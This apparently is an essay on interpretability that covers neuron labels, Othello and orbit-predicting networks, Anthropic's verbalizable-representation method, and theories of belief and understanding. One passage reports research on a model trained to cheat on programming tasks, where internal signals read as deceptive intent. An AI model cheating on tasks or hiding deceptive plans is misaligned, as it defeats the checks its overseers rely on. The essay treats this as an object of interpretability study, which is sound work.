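In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2's neurons. They checked whether each neuron was active for all and only the texts that fitted its label, and whether changing the neuron changed the model's behaviour as the label implied. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The labels had seemed good partly because a description of a neuron's strongest responses can leave out most of what the neuron does.

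A label can also be nearly right. In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs and turn over each other's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and probes could recover the position of the discs from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations as if a disc had been turned over, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that the network used this information to make its predictions. But Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes worked much better with the labels "mine" and "theirs" than with "black" and "white". The network seems to have represented the discs relative to the player about to move.

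Vafa, Chang and colleagues also question the word "board" in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict Othello moves, then trained it further to output the whole board. The network often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. It had apparently recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict those moves.

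They also gave networks new tasks that depended only on the position of the discs. A network that used the board should treat two games alike if they have reached the same position by different moves. A transformer (the type of network used in language models) that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 on a measure of this, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. So the transformer didn't rely on the information about the board when it learned something new, although that information was useful for predicting moves.

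### Learning orbits without learning gravity

Vafa and colleagues asked the same question about planets. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and Newton's law of gravitation explains these movements by a force:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's theory also lets us calculate things that Kepler's doesn't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. If a network learns to predict orbits, has it learned anything like Newton's law?

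#### Training and predictions

The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, with orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. They left out the planets' pull on one another because it is very small. For each system, they recorded the positions of the sun and planets every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position in each sequence.

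The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions (an R² above 0.9999), even for solar systems it had not been trained on, and it could generate long orbits accurately. Someone who saw only these results might look for a state inside the network and label it "gravity".

#### Testing for Newton's law

To test whether that would be justified, Vafa and colleagues examined the network's *inductive bias*, or how it tends to generalise from a few examples. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn new quantities that depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets containing such quantities and trained the network further on each. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

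The researchers then trained the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct answer for 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for formulas as BACON does, to find one that fitted its predictions.

They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

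F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

This formula includes neither the distance nor the second mass, and its right-hand side always lies between about 0.54 and 1. By Newton's law, moving a planet from Mercury's distance to Neptune's would reduce the force by a factor of about 6,000. For comparison, the researchers trained an "oracle" model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The same method recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for every sample.

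#### What the failure means

Symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any set of predictions, so we shouldn't conclude that the network contains a cosine of a cosine. A strange formula may only mean that the predictions follow no simple rule. Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it had different laws for different samples.

The comparison with the oracle may also be somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because the sun pulls harder on a heavier planet but that planet is also harder to accelerate. The mass does affect how far the planet moves the sun. But the network received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the Earth's distance from the sun, and Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. The network may therefore have had little chance to learn the masses, which the oracle received directly.

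This doesn't explain the failure in our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the force always points towards the sun, whose position was in the data. It also doesn't explain the formulas that leave out distance. The study is therefore good evidence that predicting orbits accurately doesn't require Newton's law, and that this network had not learned the law in a form it could use elsewhere.

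The result may not hold for every network design. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a different type of network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), assumes that the reason for the transformer's failure remains unclear.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Researchers label a sparse autoencoder's feature according to the texts that activate it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead label a pattern with the word that it tends to make the model output.

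For each word in a model's vocabulary, the method calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts so that the result doesn't depend on how one prompt uses the word. Researchers can then take the activations at any point and list the words that those activations most strongly make more likely, even if the model never produces them.

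Researchers no longer choose the labels, but the labels still mean something only to people who read English. If somebody swapped "spider" and "ant" in the table that turns the model's output into letters, the labels would swap too, but the model's internal calculations would stay the same.

#### Swapping a spider for an ant

The most direct experiments used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list of favoured words included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 questions worked 70 per cent of the time.

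The researchers also exchanged the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" pattern already contained part of the answer "8". Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, typically by about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

The model can also use the same pattern for several inferences. Swapping the "France" pattern for the "China" pattern changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anyone who identifies meaning with conceptual role should want this kind of evidence. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the change raised that to 101. Most failures occurred where the original pattern was weak, and swaps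 of number words failed especially often.

#### A correct label that some tasks ignore

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

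The pattern for "Spanish" was about equally common during all of these tasks, so a probe would have found the information every time, but the model used the pattern for only some of them. It must have had another source of information about the language for writing the continuation. Whether the model uses this state therefore depends on the task, which fits Harding's decision to define use for a particular task.

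#### Is it a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space, a name as neutral as McDermott's G0034. They also call it a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The second name needs an argument, and theirs rests on an experiment. When they suppressed the strongest J-space patterns, the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the tone of a text about as well as before, but it did much worse at translating, completing analogies and reasoning in several steps. Anthropic's summary calls this a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", which goes further than listing the tasks.

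Anthropic also published comments from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda reports there that his team replicated the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models have a space for intermediate results, and treats its similarity to the workspace in the brain as a separate, philosophical claim. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, find many parallels but important differences, such as the model's lack of a body and lasting memories of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

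The method has limits that matter more for meaning. It finds only concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary, and it sometimes lists words that make no sense to the researchers. The list also has no structure. If it contained "sun", "planet" and "attracts", we couldn't tell which body attracted which, whereas the brackets in ATTRACTS(sun, planet) at least record that.

### From words to beliefs

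A list of words also doesn't show what attitude the model takes to them. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. As it began to answer ordinary programming requests, the list contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a representation of deceptive intent. However, the words already appeared after the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat, before it learned to cheat. They might reflect a plan to deceive, or only a subject that came up often in its training. The signal grew stronger once the model learned to cheat, which gives some support to the idea that the words reflect a plan.

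Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to identify an AI system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. We explain people by their attitudes, and he thinks this is likely to be central to explaining AI too. He proposes the challenge of "thought logging", which is building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. Such a log might record that the model believes the nucleus attracts the electron, or that it is only supposing so for a puzzle, rather than just listing "nucleus, electron, attracts".

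Such a log would be far more informative than a list of words, but researchers with different theories of content could write different logs. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about which log is correct.

Experiments could still rule out many logs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* requires that a model use its beliefs, and suggests checking whether the model's answers get worse when researchers make a supposed belief less accurate. If researchers changed the state labelled "the nucleus attracts the electron" and none of the model's answers about atoms changed, they would have no reason to call that state a belief about atoms.

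### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think such discoveries make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models only imitate patterns in text. They add that the discoveries support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of understanding. Their own theory has several tiers. At the lowest, a model has concepts, meaning that it connects the many forms in which one thing can appear. Above that, it keeps track of facts about the world. At the highest, it replaces memorised cases with a compact principle that covers them.

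By this standard, the orbit network could have some understanding of where planets go without having the principle that explains their motion. This describes the result better than saying that the network does or doesn't understand gravity. The theory doesn't answer Searle, because it assumes that understanding consists in how a system connects what it has learned.

Beckmann and Queloz also say that the models differ from people because they use several dissimilar mechanisms at once. For example, researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. A label based on the model's explanation would therefore have been wrong.

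People also use a mixture of methods. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 8, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand multiplication. So such a mixture in a system may not mean that it has only a collection of tricks.
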